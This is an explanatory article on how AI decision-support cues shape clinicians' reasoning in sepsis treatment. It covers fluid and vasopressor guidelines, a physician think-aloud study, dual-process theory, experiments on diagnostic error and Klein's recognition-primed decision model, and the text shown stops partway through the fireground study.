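# How AI cues shape clinicians' reasoning: dual-process theory, recognition-primed decisions and reliance on advice

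## A treatment decision in sepsis and the AI information around it

Clinical decision support software gives doctors and nurses information about a particular patient while they are deciding what to do. Early systems applied rules that experts wrote. Many newer ones use machine learning to find patterns in the records of thousands of past patients, then use those patterns to estimate a new patient's risk or propose a treatment. Researchers have mostly judged these systems by whether clinicians follow good recommendations and ignore bad ones. But the screen that shows a recommendation often shows other information too, such as a risk score or a list of options, and a clinician may respond to any of it.

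Sepsis treatment in intensive care is a useful case for studying how AI cues shape clinicians' reasoning, because the decisions are urgent and even the best guidelines leave a good part of them to the doctor's judgment.

### Sepsis and its treatments

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. Organs such as the kidneys and lungs begin to fail. In *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international guideline for adult patients, Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) report about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, the circulation also fails, and blood pressure stays low even after the patient receives fluid. *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* (2026) reports that mortality in septic shock frequently exceeds 40%.

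Antibiotics treat the infection, while doctors have to keep blood flowing to the organs. They most closely watch mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. Below roughly 60 millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), the blood supply to the organs falls along with the pressure. The guideline panel recommends a first target of 65 mm Hg, and suggests 60 to 65 mm Hg for patients aged 65 or older.

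Intravenous fluids are salt solutions that run through a tube into a vein. They add volume to the circulation, so more blood returns to the heart, which can then pump more out. Some patients respond well and others hardly at all. Surplus fluid leaks into the tissues, including the lungs, where it can make it harder for oxygen to reach the blood.

Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, mainly by narrowing the blood vessels. Norepinephrine is the usual first choice, and if its dose keeps rising, doctors often add a second drug, vasopressin. Vasopressors can disturb heart rhythm.

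Diuretics make the kidneys pass more urine. In sepsis, doctors use them later in the illness to remove fluid they gave earlier. A patient may therefore need fluid on Monday and diuretics on Wednesday, and doctors have to decide when to switch.

### Why guidelines leave the dose and timing open

For patients in septic shock, or whose organs are short of blood because of sepsis, Prescott and colleagues suggest at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. For a man of average height who weighs 80 kilograms, that is 2.4 litres. "Suggest" marks a conditional recommendation, which means the panel thinks most patients would want the treatment but a substantial proportion would not, so clinicians should weigh the circumstances. The figure of 30 comes from observational studies, and no trial has compared different starting volumes in sepsis.

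If the organs are still short of blood after that first dose, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. This suggestion is based on four randomised trials with 3,320 patients, which gave a pooled risk ratio for death of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10). One of the four, CLOVERS, assigned 1,563 patients at 60 US centres either to more fluid or to less fluid with earlier vasopressors. *Advances in resuscitation and deresuscitation* (2025) reports that 14.9% of the liberal group and 14.0% of the restrictive group had died in hospital by day 90.

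Even when two treatment strategies have equal average outcomes, the choice between them may matter for some patients. Among 196 CLOVERS patients with advanced chronic kidney disease, for example, mortality was lower under the restrictive strategy. This is weak evidence, because researchers picked out the subgroup after the trial was over.

The timing of vasopressors is just as unsettled. The panel suggests giving fluid first and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, but it grades the evidence for this as very low in certainty. It allows both at once in patients who are visibly unstable. Hospital records are a poor guide to timing because the sickest patients tend to get vasopressors soonest and also die most often. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026) reports that debate has shifted from whether early vasopressors are better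 for everyone to which patients should receive them first.

After shock resolves, doctors must decide whether to remove fluid. *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* (2026) says that at this point "the fluid question inverts." Prescott and colleagues suggest active fluid removal once the acute phase is over, again with very low certainty. Only three of the 13 trials they considered, with 184 patients in total, focused on sepsis. The risk ratio for death among sepsis patients was 1.33, with an interval from 0.75 to 2.34, which is compatible with a quarter fewer deaths or more than twice as many. The panel leaned towards removal partly because its patient representatives cared a great deal about avoiding swelling. It lists what a doctor should consider (heart and lung function, vasopressor dose, the course of the illness, swelling, weight, fluid balance) but gives no formula for combining these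 factors.

A doctor who knows the guideline by heart still has to choose the amount and the hour.

### The case of Richard Sullivan

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied decisions of this kind in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four real patients, who were given invented names. The patients' records came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of intensive care stays at a large academic hospital in the northeastern United States.

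One of the four is "Richard Sullivan", a man in his 70s who has been in intensive care for 52 hours. He is on more than one vasopressor, and his need for oxygen is rising, possibly because he has too much fluid in his body. One physician who reviewed his record thought that heart failure and poor kidney function would make it harder to give him fluid. Another noted that his fluid balance was "quite positive", meaning he had taken in much more than he had lost. The physicians had to recommend a plan for fluids, vasopressors and diuretics over the next four hours.

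More fluid might support his blood pressure and let the team reduce the vasopressors, but if his lungs already contain excess fluid, it will make his breathing worse. Diuretics might clear his lungs, but they would also remove volume from his circulation when he already needs vasopressors to maintain his blood pressure. Waiting avoids both risks for four hours, but his oxygen needs may keep rising during that time.

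Diuretics may also achieve less in a patient like him. *Clinical Parameters Associated with Achieving Negative Fluid Balance in Critically Ill Patients* (2026) covers 1,764 intensive care patients who received the diuretic furosemide. Those with a mean arterial pressure of 75 or below lost on average only 33 millilitres more than they took in over 24 hours, against 899 millilitres for those above 90. Patients on norepinephrine also lost less. The records come from a single centre and cannot separate the effect of low pressure from that of being sicker in general. They also don't show whether losing more fluid helped the patients.

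It is not obvious which phase of treatment Richard is in. The guideline panel counts a patient as still in the acute phase if vasopressor doses are rising or remain high, or if the patient still needs more volume. Two competent doctors could disagree about whether a man on several vasopressors on his third day meets that definition. The clinicians who treated him gave no fluids and continued multiple vasopressors, but this does not establish what would have been best.

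### What an AI display could show about him

Physicians in the study saw Richard's record much as a hospital system would present it. It included 56 indicators, such as vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatments, each with its history and an arrow showing its recent trend. It also included a written summary of 200 to 300 words. Most physicians also saw a box on the screen labeled "Sepsis AI".

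The program behind the box searched its database for the 100 patients whose condition was most like Richard's and drew its information from how their doctors had treated them and how they had fared. A display can present that information in several forms. In the table, the recommended plan and the naming of diuretics come from what Sivaraman and colleagues showed for Richard, while the oxygen example is only an illustration.

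| Item on the display | What it could show about Richard | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended plan | Wean him off the second vasopressor | The plan that comes out best, judged by other doctors' choices or by patients' outcomes |
| Risk score | His estimated chance of dying during this hospital stay | The share of the similar patients who died |
| Unusual finding | A feature that sets him apart, such as an exceptionally high need for oxygen | A comparison of his record with those of the similar patients |
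| Other doctors' actions | How often doctors gave diuretics in such cases | A count among the similar patients |
| Named treatment | The word "diuretics" among the options | The layout of the screen, with no calculation about whether diuretics would help |

Some displays combined these. In an interactive version, the physician could select a plan, such as diuretics with the vasopressors unchanged, and see the estimated risk of death for similar patients who had received it. If fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received the plan, the program gave no estimate.

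Most AI research on sepsis treatment has focused on recommending a treatment plan. Prescott and colleagues describe a model that learned from past cases when to add vasopressin. It proposed adding the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while clinicians had waited until 0.37. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, hospitals have not adopted any of the systems that recommend sepsis treatments, partly out of concern about bias and partly because the recommendations fit badly with how experts already decide. That is one reason to ask what other information on the screen might help a doctor.

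### Clinical cues, AI cues, advice and explanations

A clinical cue is a finding about the patient that a clinician uses to judge the case. Richard's blood pressure is a cue. His skin colour is too, because the guideline panel lists mottled skin and an ashen appearance among the signs of unstable shock. *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes such cues as sensory signals that direct clinicians' attention and activate their knowledge, though novices often miss them.

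An AI cue is one discrete piece of AI-derived information on a display. Every row of the table is an example. An AI cue may concern the same fact as a clinical cue. Richard's oxygen requirement is a clinical cue when the doctor reads it from the chart. If the program picks that number out of the 56 indicators and marks it as unusual, the mark is an AI cue. It gives the doctor a comparison with 100 other patients and a reason to look at this number before the rest. Other AI cues provide information that the doctor could not get by examining Richard, such as what other doctors did for people like him.

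Advice is the AI's recommended diagnosis or treatment, taken as a whole. "Wean him off the second vasopressor" is advice, and a doctor can follow it, refuse it or follow it in part. A risk score is not advice, because a high chance of death is not an action the doctor can carry out. The word "diuretics" in a list of options is not advice either.

A recommendation on the screen is an AI cue that gives advice, but a display can show many AI cues without giving any. A doctor can still infer a recommendation that nobody wrote down if the interactive display shows clearly lower mortality with diuretics than with the alternatives. Sivaraman and colleagues classed that situation as a recommended plan too.

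An explanation is information about why the AI gave its advice. Most research on AI-assisted decisions works with a simple sequence in which the program makes a recommendation, perhaps with an explanation, and the user either accepts it or keeps to their own judgment. The explanation is meant to help the user tell good advice from bad. A flagged finding can serve as an explanation, for instance if the display recommends diuretics and flags the rising need for oxygen as the reason. If the display shows the same flag without a recommendation, there is no advice to explain, but the flag is still an AI cue and the doctor may still act on it.

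A single item on an AI display may change how a doctor thinks about a patient, even when the doctor rejects the recommendation. Suppose a doctor reads the recommendation to wean Richard off his second vasopressor and rejects it because Richard's blood pressure looks too fragile. Diuretics were also on the screen, and a doctor who had meant to wait may now wonder whether to take some fluid off. We would miss this influence if we checked only whether the doctor took the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues propose that separate items can have this kind of influence, and physicians in their study considered diuretics for Richard more often when a display named them.

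## Dual-process theory: intuitive and analytic reasoning in medicine

Dual-process theory is a family of psychological theories which hold that people think in two ways, one intuitive and one reflective. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) calls it the dominant model of diagnostic reasoning. A doctor who opens Richard Sullivan's chart and at once thinks "too much fluid" is reasoning intuitively. Adding up Sullivan's fluid intake since admission, then imagining his next four hours without the second vasopressor, is reflective reasoning.

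Experiments with doctors have mostly failed to support the idea that intuition causes diagnostic errors and reflection corrects them. Many writers on diagnostic error add this idea to dual-process theory, but the most careful versions of the theory do not include it.

### What defines the two types

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define Type 1 processing by its autonomy, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears. It needs no deliberate attention and uses little working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Examples include recognising a face and any skill practised until it is automatic.

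Type 2 processing uses a lot of working memory. It makes hypothetical thinking possible by letting people keep an imagined situation separate from the real one. To work out what diuretics would do to Richard, a doctor must picture him with less fluid in his circulation while keeping track of how much he has now.

Psychologists have attributed many other properties to the two types. Evans and Stanovich treat most of these as correlates, which often accompany a type but do not define it.

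| Property | Type 1 | Type 2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Not required | Required | Defining |
| Operation | Autonomous once triggered | Supports hypothetical thinking | Defining |
| Speed | Usually fast | Usually slow | Correlate |
| Awareness | Usually nonconscious | Usually conscious | Correlate |
| Answers | Often biased | Often correct by the rules of logic or probability | Correlate |
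| Link with cognitive ability | Largely independent | Positive | Correlate |

The usual correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing, such as speed and accuracy, don't hold in every case. Someone can reason through a problem in working memory quickly and carelessly, and this is still Type 2 processing. Type 1 processing can be highly accurate if the person has long practice with cues that predict the outcome.

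Many medical authors write "System 1" and "System 2" instead of "Type 1" and "Type 2". Evans and Stanovich stopped using the "System" terms because they suggest that the brain has exactly two systems, whereas Type 1 processing includes many different processes, from emotional responses to overlearned habits.

Some of the best evidence that the two types of reasoning really differ comes from experiments that disrupt one and leave the other alone. In one task, people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, if no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Yet 71% of participants accepted this conclusion, which is true. Only 10% accepted an equally invalid argument with the absurd conclusion that some millionaires are not rich.

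Psychologists call this belief bias. When experimenters made people hurry, or gave them something else to remember while they reasoned, belief bias grew and logical accuracy fell. If time pressure and memory load had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, and both logic and belief should have affected their answers less.

### Override or competition

Theorists disagree about how the two types combine. In the default-interventionist version, which Evans and Stanovich favour, Type 1 processing supplies an answer first. Type 2 processing may then override it, but often does not. In the parallel version, both types start together and compete to determine the response.

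*Dual processing model of medical decision-making* notes that nobody has made clear how, in the parallel version, the mind resolves a conflict between the Type 1 and Type 2 answers. Evans and Stanovich add that the Type 1 answer nearly always arrives much sooner, so it would have to wait for the Type 2 answer. They also think working memory is too limited for people to run Type 2 processing all the time.

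The two versions explain a wrong diagnosis differently. On the default-interventionist account, it happens only when intuition supplies a bad answer and reflection fails to replace it, sometimes because reflection never starts. People are less likely to rethink an answer that feels right, and Evans and Stanovich report that this happens even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. On the parallel account, the doctor may have been working towards the right answer and the wrong one at the same time, but settled on the wrong one.

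*Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology* (Türkoğlu and Demir, 2026) describes a hybrid model meant to explain what prompts reflection. In this model, several Type 1 answers can arise at once, and effortful reasoning begins only if a monitoring process detects a conflict between them.

### A shingles rash in Croskerry's model

In *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning*, Croskerry (2009) applied dual-process theory to the steps a doctor takes to reach a diagnosis. One of the examples is shingles, a painful rash that appears when the chickenpox virus reactivates in a nerve. The rash usually stays within a dermatome, the strip of skin that a single spinal nerve supplies, so it stops at the midline of the body.

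In the model's first step, the doctor either recognises the patient's presentation or does not. For example, a man may come in with a band of blisters on the left side of his chest. A student who has never seen shingles has to analyse the individual features, while an experienced doctor thinks of shingles immediately and without effort. Other Type 1 responses, such as liking or disliking the patient, can arise at the same moment, and the doctor may be unaware of their influence.

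The experienced doctor has retrieved an illness script, a stored pattern of how a disease usually arises and shows itself. Raharjanti, Wiguna and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, describe its three parts:

- Enabling conditions make the disease more or less likely. For shingles, they include older age and a weakened immune system.
- The fault is what has gone wrong in the body, here the reactivated virus.
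- The consequences are the signs and symptoms, here pain and a rash on one side.

The first facts about a patient activate one or more scripts. Later facts strengthen some and weaken others, and the best match becomes the likely diagnosis. If no script fits, or too many do, the doctor has to reason more deliberately. Experts rely more on enabling conditions and consequences, which they can establish early in the consultation, while novices rely more on the fault.

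In Croskerry's model, the doctor may then check the first impression. If the blisters cross the midline or do not follow a dermatome, the doctor can use Type 2 reasoning to overrule the diagnosis of shingles and reassess. Croskerry calls this a rational override. It takes mental effort, so a tired or distracted doctor is less likely to manage it. In the final step, which Croskerry calls calibration, the doctor may combine the results of both kinds of reasoning before settling on a diagnosis.

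Intuition can also override analytic reasoning. Croskerry describes a physician who has learned a decision rule for estimating the probability of a pulmonary embolus, a blood clot in the lungs. The physician accepts that the rule is the best approach, but follows intuition instead for a particular patient. Occasionally this is wise, because the physician has noticed something that the rule leaves out, but Croskerry considers it irrational as a general strategy.

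Practice shifts reasoning from analytic to intuitive. Each time a student reasons through a shingles rash, the pattern becomes more familiar, until the student recognizes the rash instead of analyzing it. Croskerry also classes recognition-primed decisions, which the psychologist Gary Klein studied in experts, as mainly intuitive.

In this model, an unfamiliar case goes straight to analysis, so the model is not purely default-interventionist. Raharjanti and colleagues contrast it with Thierry Pelaccia's view that analysis always follows intuition, to confirm or refute what it suggests. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues describe the same order in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, in which experience supplies one or more hypotheses almost instantly and slower reasoning by formal rules then leads to the final diagnosis. A doctor who thinks of shingles will always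 test the idea somehow on Pelaccia's view, but may not on Croskerry's. Even when doctors do test it, the first impression still has some influence because it determines which hypotheses they test.

### Does slowing down prevent errors?

Croskerry reports that autopsies contradict the earlier diagnosis in 20% to 40% of cases. A common remedy is to tell doctors to slow down, on the grounds that errors come from fast thinking. That argument depends on four premises: a fast diagnosis is a Type 1 diagnosis, Type 1 processing causes most errors, doctors will correct these errors if they have time to reflect, and they can tell when they need to reflect.

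Evans and Stanovich reject using speed to classify reasoning as intuitive or analytic. A doctor who spends two minutes on a written case has time for both, so the total time cannot show which one produced the diagnosis.

They also call it a fallacy to blame Type 1 processing for all bad thinking. Croskerry's own comparison of the types lists errors as "relatively common" in Type 1 and "rare" in Type 2. Among other evidence, Croskerry cites a large study of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, in which the rate of diagnostic error was 10 times as high when patients had no chest pain. Recognition clearly does badly with such patients, but they are harder to diagnose by any method, so the figure does not show how much better analysis would have done.

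Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) directly examined how speed relates to error in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 117 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) at two Dutch medical centres and one American one. The residents first judged how likely a given diagnosis was in each of six written cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled a case from the first round but had a different correct diagnosis.

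The researchers hoped to induce availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, for instance because the doctor has just seen it. They randomly assigned residents to two groups that saw different first-round cases, so each group served as a control for the other.

The attempt failed, as residents who had just seen a disease were not significantly more likely to diagnose it in a look-alike case. The researchers therefore compared all correct diagnoses with all incorrect ones. After adjustment for case length, residents averaged 115 seconds when they were right and 129 seconds when they were wrong.

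Earlier studies had found that fast doctors were at least as accurate as slow ones, but this could mean that better doctors work faster. Staal and colleagues ruled out that explanation by comparing each resident's correct diagnoses with the same resident's errors. Their result still does not show that extra time does harm, because they randomly assigned the first-round cases but not the time spent on them. Doctors diagnose easy cases faster and are more likely to get them right, and residents did rate the cases they got right as less complex.

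Researchers have tested this more directly by telling doctors either to hurry or to be thorough. They have found no difference in accuracy, although severe time limits increased errors among novices in one study.

An exploratory comparison gives one hint in the other direction. When residents wrongly gave the diagnosis from the first round, they took 115 seconds, the same as for correct answers, while other errors took 136 seconds. The comparison included only 28 of these bias errors, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). If it is real, bias leads to faster errors than other causes do, and averaging all errors together hides this.

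Extra time may not help a doctor who lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) ran a similar two-round experiment with 62 residents at one Dutch hospital, then tested their knowledge of the diseases. Residents saw 24 findings for each disease and had at most two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to it. The researchers scored only the discriminating features, which distinguish a disease from similar ones, and split the residents into higher- and lower-scoring halves.

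Each resident had four cases that resembled a disease from the first round. The lower-scoring residents wrongly gave the earlier diagnosis 0.97 times on average, against 0.35 for the higher-scoring ones (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.28 to 0.95). Both halves spent between 79 and 80 seconds on these cases, so the better-informed residents did not avoid the error by thinking for longer. Residents in general spent about four seconds longer on a case when they had seen a look-alike first. They may have been more wary, but the lower-scoring residents still made the error more often.

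The experiment provides weaker evidence about bias itself. Across all residents, seeing a look-alike first did not significantly increase these errors (p = 0.43). Among the lower-scoring half, the errors rose from 0.61 to 0.97, but the increase narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The researchers also measured residents' knowledge but did not vary it experimentally, so the higher-scoring residents may have differed in some other way. However, Mamede and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by their group in which an exercise to improve physicians' knowledge of diseases made them less susceptible to bias, which makes a causal role for knowledge more plausible.

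Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, used an eye-tracker to see what residents looked at before they made an error. Nineteen residents diagnosed 12 written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis that supposedly came from a colleague and was right in half the cases. One case described a 32-year-old woman who was having fertility treatment and had pain in her lower right abdomen. The correct diagnosis was ovarian torsion, a twisted ovary, and the wrong suggestion was appendicitis.

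Residents diagnosed 57% of cases correctly after a correct suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. Every case came with a suggestion, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from correct suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones doing harm.

The results did not match the researchers' prediction that residents would look longest at the information that fitted their final diagnosis, whether that diagnosis was right or wrong. The table gives the average time residents spent looking at findings relevant to the correct diagnosis and their total time on the case.

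| Suggestion | Final diagnosis | Time on findings for the correct diagnosis | Total time | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 4.0 seconds | 69 seconds | 64 |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.9 seconds | 68 seconds | 48 |
| Wrong | Correct | 6.3 seconds | 86 seconds | 22 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.9 seconds | 71 seconds | 88 |

Residents who made a wrong diagnosis after a wrong suggestion had looked at the relevant findings for about as long as residents given a correct suggestion, so they had not simply overlooked them. Residents who overcame a wrong suggestion looked longer, which is the best support in these experiments for the idea that further thought corrects errors. But there were only 22 such diagnoses, and it is unclear whether the residents looked longer before or after they thought of the correct diagnosis. A resident who already suspected a twisted ovary, for example, would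 naturally return to the findings that supported it.

Some authors suggest that doctors slow down only when necessary, which requires them to notice when they are likely to be wrong. In the 2021 experiment, residents were about 12 percentage points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their errors, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. However, residents who were more confident overall were hardly more accurate, and average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in accuracy. In the eye-tracking experiment, average confidence stayed between 64% and 67% regardless of whether the suggestion or the diagnosis was correct, so those residents could hardly have used their confidence to judge when to reconsider.

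### Missing knowledge or biased reasoning

Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argues that doctors make errors in both kinds of reasoning because they lack access to the right knowledge. Norman attributes the difference between the two to the kind of knowledge the doctor retrieves, and does not regard them as independent processes. For example, a doctor who remembers a very similar patient can answer quickly, while one who remembers only the general features of several diseases has to work through them. If this is right, doctors will gain more from learning to tell similar diseases apart than from general warnings about hasty thinking.

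Those who stress bias can point to reviews of real cases. Mamede and colleagues cite an investigation of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals. The investigators attributed only about 3% to gaps in knowledge and the vast majority to flawed reasoning. In one example, a doctor wrongly diagnosed sepsis in a patient with a high white blood cell count. A high count often means infection, but this patient's was stable and associated with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder. The investigators classed the mistake as giving a finding too much weight.

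Mamede and colleagues interpret the same case differently. A doctor might know of the syndrome but not that it can present this way, and would then have no reason to doubt the infection. Reviewers who can identify a doctor's error can seldom establish its cause. They also know how the case ended, and Staal and colleagues warn in their eye-tracking paper that this knowledge can lead assessors to overestimate how easily the doctor could have made the right diagnosis at the time.

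A better argument for bias is that the same doctor performs worse in some conditions than in others. Croskerry cites evidence that error rates can increase fivefold with fatigue and sleep deprivation, and doctors do not lose that much knowledge overnight. Similarly, in the eye-tracking experiment, the same residents were right much less often when a colleague's suggestion was wrong, although a correct suggestion may also have given some of them an idea they lacked.

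Norman's position is compatible with these results, since fatigue or a misleading suggestion might keep doctors from accessing knowledge they have. But then the two sides are describing nearly the same event, even though they still disagree about what to teach. If a recent case or a colleague's remark keeps the right disease from coming to mind, one side will call it bias and the other a failure of access.

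Sánchez reports that training aimed only at reducing bias has had inconsistent benefits, and that biases and knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure to a similar degree. In *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie suggest that the tradition of seeing medicine as both an art and a science may have made clinicians reluctant to engage with cognitive science. This might explain why some doctors dismiss training about bias, but it does not show that the training works.

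The most plausible interpretation of the experiments is that bias and knowledge interact. A misleading first impression does the most harm when the doctor does not know the finding that would show it is wrong.

### Do the two types hold together?

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, argue that researchers should abandon the distinction altogether. Authors often sort mental processes into two opposed types by whether they are conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown these four properties to vary together, and that there are good reasons to think they do not. A skilled typist, for instance, types on purpose and can stop at will but uses almost no effort, so typing has some properties of each type.

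Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018), a group that includes Evans and Stanovich, replied that this criticism applies to an outdated version of the theory. A dual-process theory needs only one property that divides the two types, and the others need not line up with it. Evans and Stanovich had answered a similar objection in 2013. Critics had calculated that six paired properties allow 64 combinations, of which the theory supposedly permits only two. Evans and Stanovich replied that they knew of no theorist who had claimed such perfect alignment, and that very few of the properties define the types.

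Melnikoff and Bargh object that the theory cannot make any predictions if its defining property correlates with nothing else. They also quote passages in which the theory's defenders describe Type 1 processing as fast, autonomous and undemanding, as if these properties went together.

If speed need not correlate with type, defenders of dual-process theory cannot use a fast answer as evidence of Type 1 processing. But the theory can still make testable predictions, contrary to Melnikoff and Bargh's claim that nothing would be left to predict. If the types are defined in terms of working memory, a second memory task should disrupt Type 2 reasoning and largely spare Type 1. The experiments on belief bias found results consistent with this prediction.

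Other critics accept much of the evidence but doubt that explaining it requires two separate kinds of process. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argues that their default-interventionist model resembles the single-process theory they oppose. Türkoğlu and Demir describe accounts in which reflection is a higher level of organisation that makes conscious use of Type 1 mechanisms.

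The assumed link between processing type and correctness has also weakened. *Emotion Beyond Bias* discusses the proposal that people can reach logically sound answers through Type 1 processing. If they can, a sound answer is not evidence that someone reflected. A central problem in the field, according to *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, is the habit of treating intuition and deliberation as mutually exclusive.

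This dispute limits what we can conclude from the experiments with residents. Mamede and colleagues took longer diagnosis times as a sign of more analytical reasoning, which is the inference that Evans and Stanovich warn against. None of the three experiments gave residents a memory task to do while they diagnosed. The results provide evidence about whether slower or better-informed doctors make fewer mistakes, but they cannot establish which type of processing produced a particular diagnosis.

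## Recognition-primed decisions: how experts act on the first workable option

The residents in the experiments on diagnosis worked through written cases, and no patient suffered if they were wrong. Researchers in naturalistic decision-making study experienced people at work, where the situation keeps changing while they decide. The field's best-known theory is the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, which Gary Klein and colleagues based on interviews with fire commanders. In the model, an expert recognises the type of situation, thinks of the usual response and carries it out if it seems workable, without comparing it with other options.

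### Why researchers left the laboratory

Before the 1980s, most decision research concerned a single event, in which a person rates a fixed set of options against stable goals and picks the best. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) lists eight features of real decisions that this research often ignored. The problem is badly defined, information is incomplete and soon out of date, and goals shift or compete. Each action changes the situation and gives feedback. Time is short, the stakes are high, several people take part, and the organisation has goals and rules of its own.

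Richard Sullivan's treatment has most of these features. If his doctors give him fluid, for example, they will also learn from his response whether he needed it.

Laboratory results may not carry over to such settings. The 1993 book cites research in which judges and parole officers recommended different sentences in a laboratory simulation than in the courtroom, because the simulation left out factors that mattered in court. Klein's *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008) reports that training and decision aids based on formal models did not improve decisions, and that people found them cumbersome and irrelevant to their work. Sivaraman and colleagues make a similar point about systems that recommend sepsis treatments.

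The US Army began funding field research on decision-making in the mid-1980s. The Navy became interested after the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down in 1988. This area of research took shape in 1989, when about 30 researchers met in Dayton, Ohio.

Field researchers give up much experimental control, since they can't randomly assign fires to commanders, and they often have no correct answer against which to score a decision. Klein later discussed these problems with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for research on the errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they note that field researchers most commonly rely on colleagues' opinions to identify experts.

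### What recognition provides

One of the fires that Klein's team studied began in the basement of a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke at the front. At the side, he found flames climbing a laundry chute, and he recognised a fire in a vertical shaft that was just getting under way. In the RPD model, recognition of this kind provides four things:

- Relevant cues are the facts worth watching, here how far up the chute the fire had spread.
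- Expectancies are what should happen next if the assessment is right. The commander expected his crews to get above the fire in time.
- Plausible goals are what he can hope to achieve, in this case putting the fire out before it took hold of the building.
- A typical action is the usual response, which was to send hoses to the first and second floors.

The crews then reported that the fire had already passed the second floor. The commander walked back to the front and saw smoke coming from under the roof. He pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke along the corridor, and concluded that the whole building was at risk. He changed his goal to search and rescue. The front stairway, which had hardly mattered before, became the main escape route. He stopped the attempt to put out the fire and called for more crews.

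When his expectation proved wrong, he reassessed what kind of fire he faced, and the new assessment led him to a different action. He did not go back to a list of options and choose the second best.

A doctor might deal with Richard in the same way, recognising him as a patient who is past the worst of septic shock and now has too much fluid. The relevant cues are his oxygen requirement and fluid balance, the goal is to clear his lungs, and the typical action is to give diuretics. The doctor also expects him to need less and less vasopressor. If the dose has to go up instead, Richard may not be past the worst.

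### Testing an action by imagining it

An expert who has time can check the typical action through mental simulation, which means imagining how it would play out in the present situation. If the action seems likely to work, the expert takes it. If it nearly works, the expert adjusts it, and if it cannot be fixed, the expert considers the next most typical action.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a rescue in which the commander considered several options in turn. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was lying face down across the metal supports of a sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness. It fastens from the front, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger her and his crew, while fastening it from behind would strain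 her back. He rejected a second standard device, a strap, for the same reason. He tried to think of another way to use the strap but found none simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens easily from behind. He did all this in less than a minute and never compared two options with each other.

Klein calls this strategy satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Fires grow quickly, so a commander who keeps looking for the best option may lose the chance to use a good one.

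The rescue also shows the risk of satisficing. The woman slipped through her ladder belt, which was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and landed in the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have been simpler and better, but he had not thought of it.

Klein's team distinguished simpler and more complex versions of the process. In the 1990s Klein added a separate function for diagnosing the situation, and the model now has three variants.

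| Variant | What is uncertain | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Simple match | Nothing important | Carries out the typical action at once |
| Diagnosing the situation | What kind of situation this is | Looks for more information, or for a story that explains the facts |
| Evaluating the action | Whether the typical action will work here | Imagines it, then accepts, adjusts or rejects it |

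Mental simulation can also help with diagnosis. The 1993 book by Klein and colleagues discusses an Israeli general who had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner that had strayed off course. The pilot seemed to prepare to land and then fled west. The general tried to imagine why a legitimate pilot would do this, could not, and decided to force the plane down. It was a lost passenger flight, and most of the people on board died.

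In the book, Klein argues that it is hard to specify a better decision strategy even in hindsight. But there was an innocent explanation that the general had not thought of. Someone who diagnoses by building stories can only choose among the stories they think of.

### The fireground study

Klein's team built the model from interviews in 1985 with 26 fire officers, who had at least 12 years' experience and 23 on average. The officers described 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, that had been unusual or hard to command. The researchers had expected the officers to compare two options at a time, which they considered a radical idea because standard theories assumed that people compared many.

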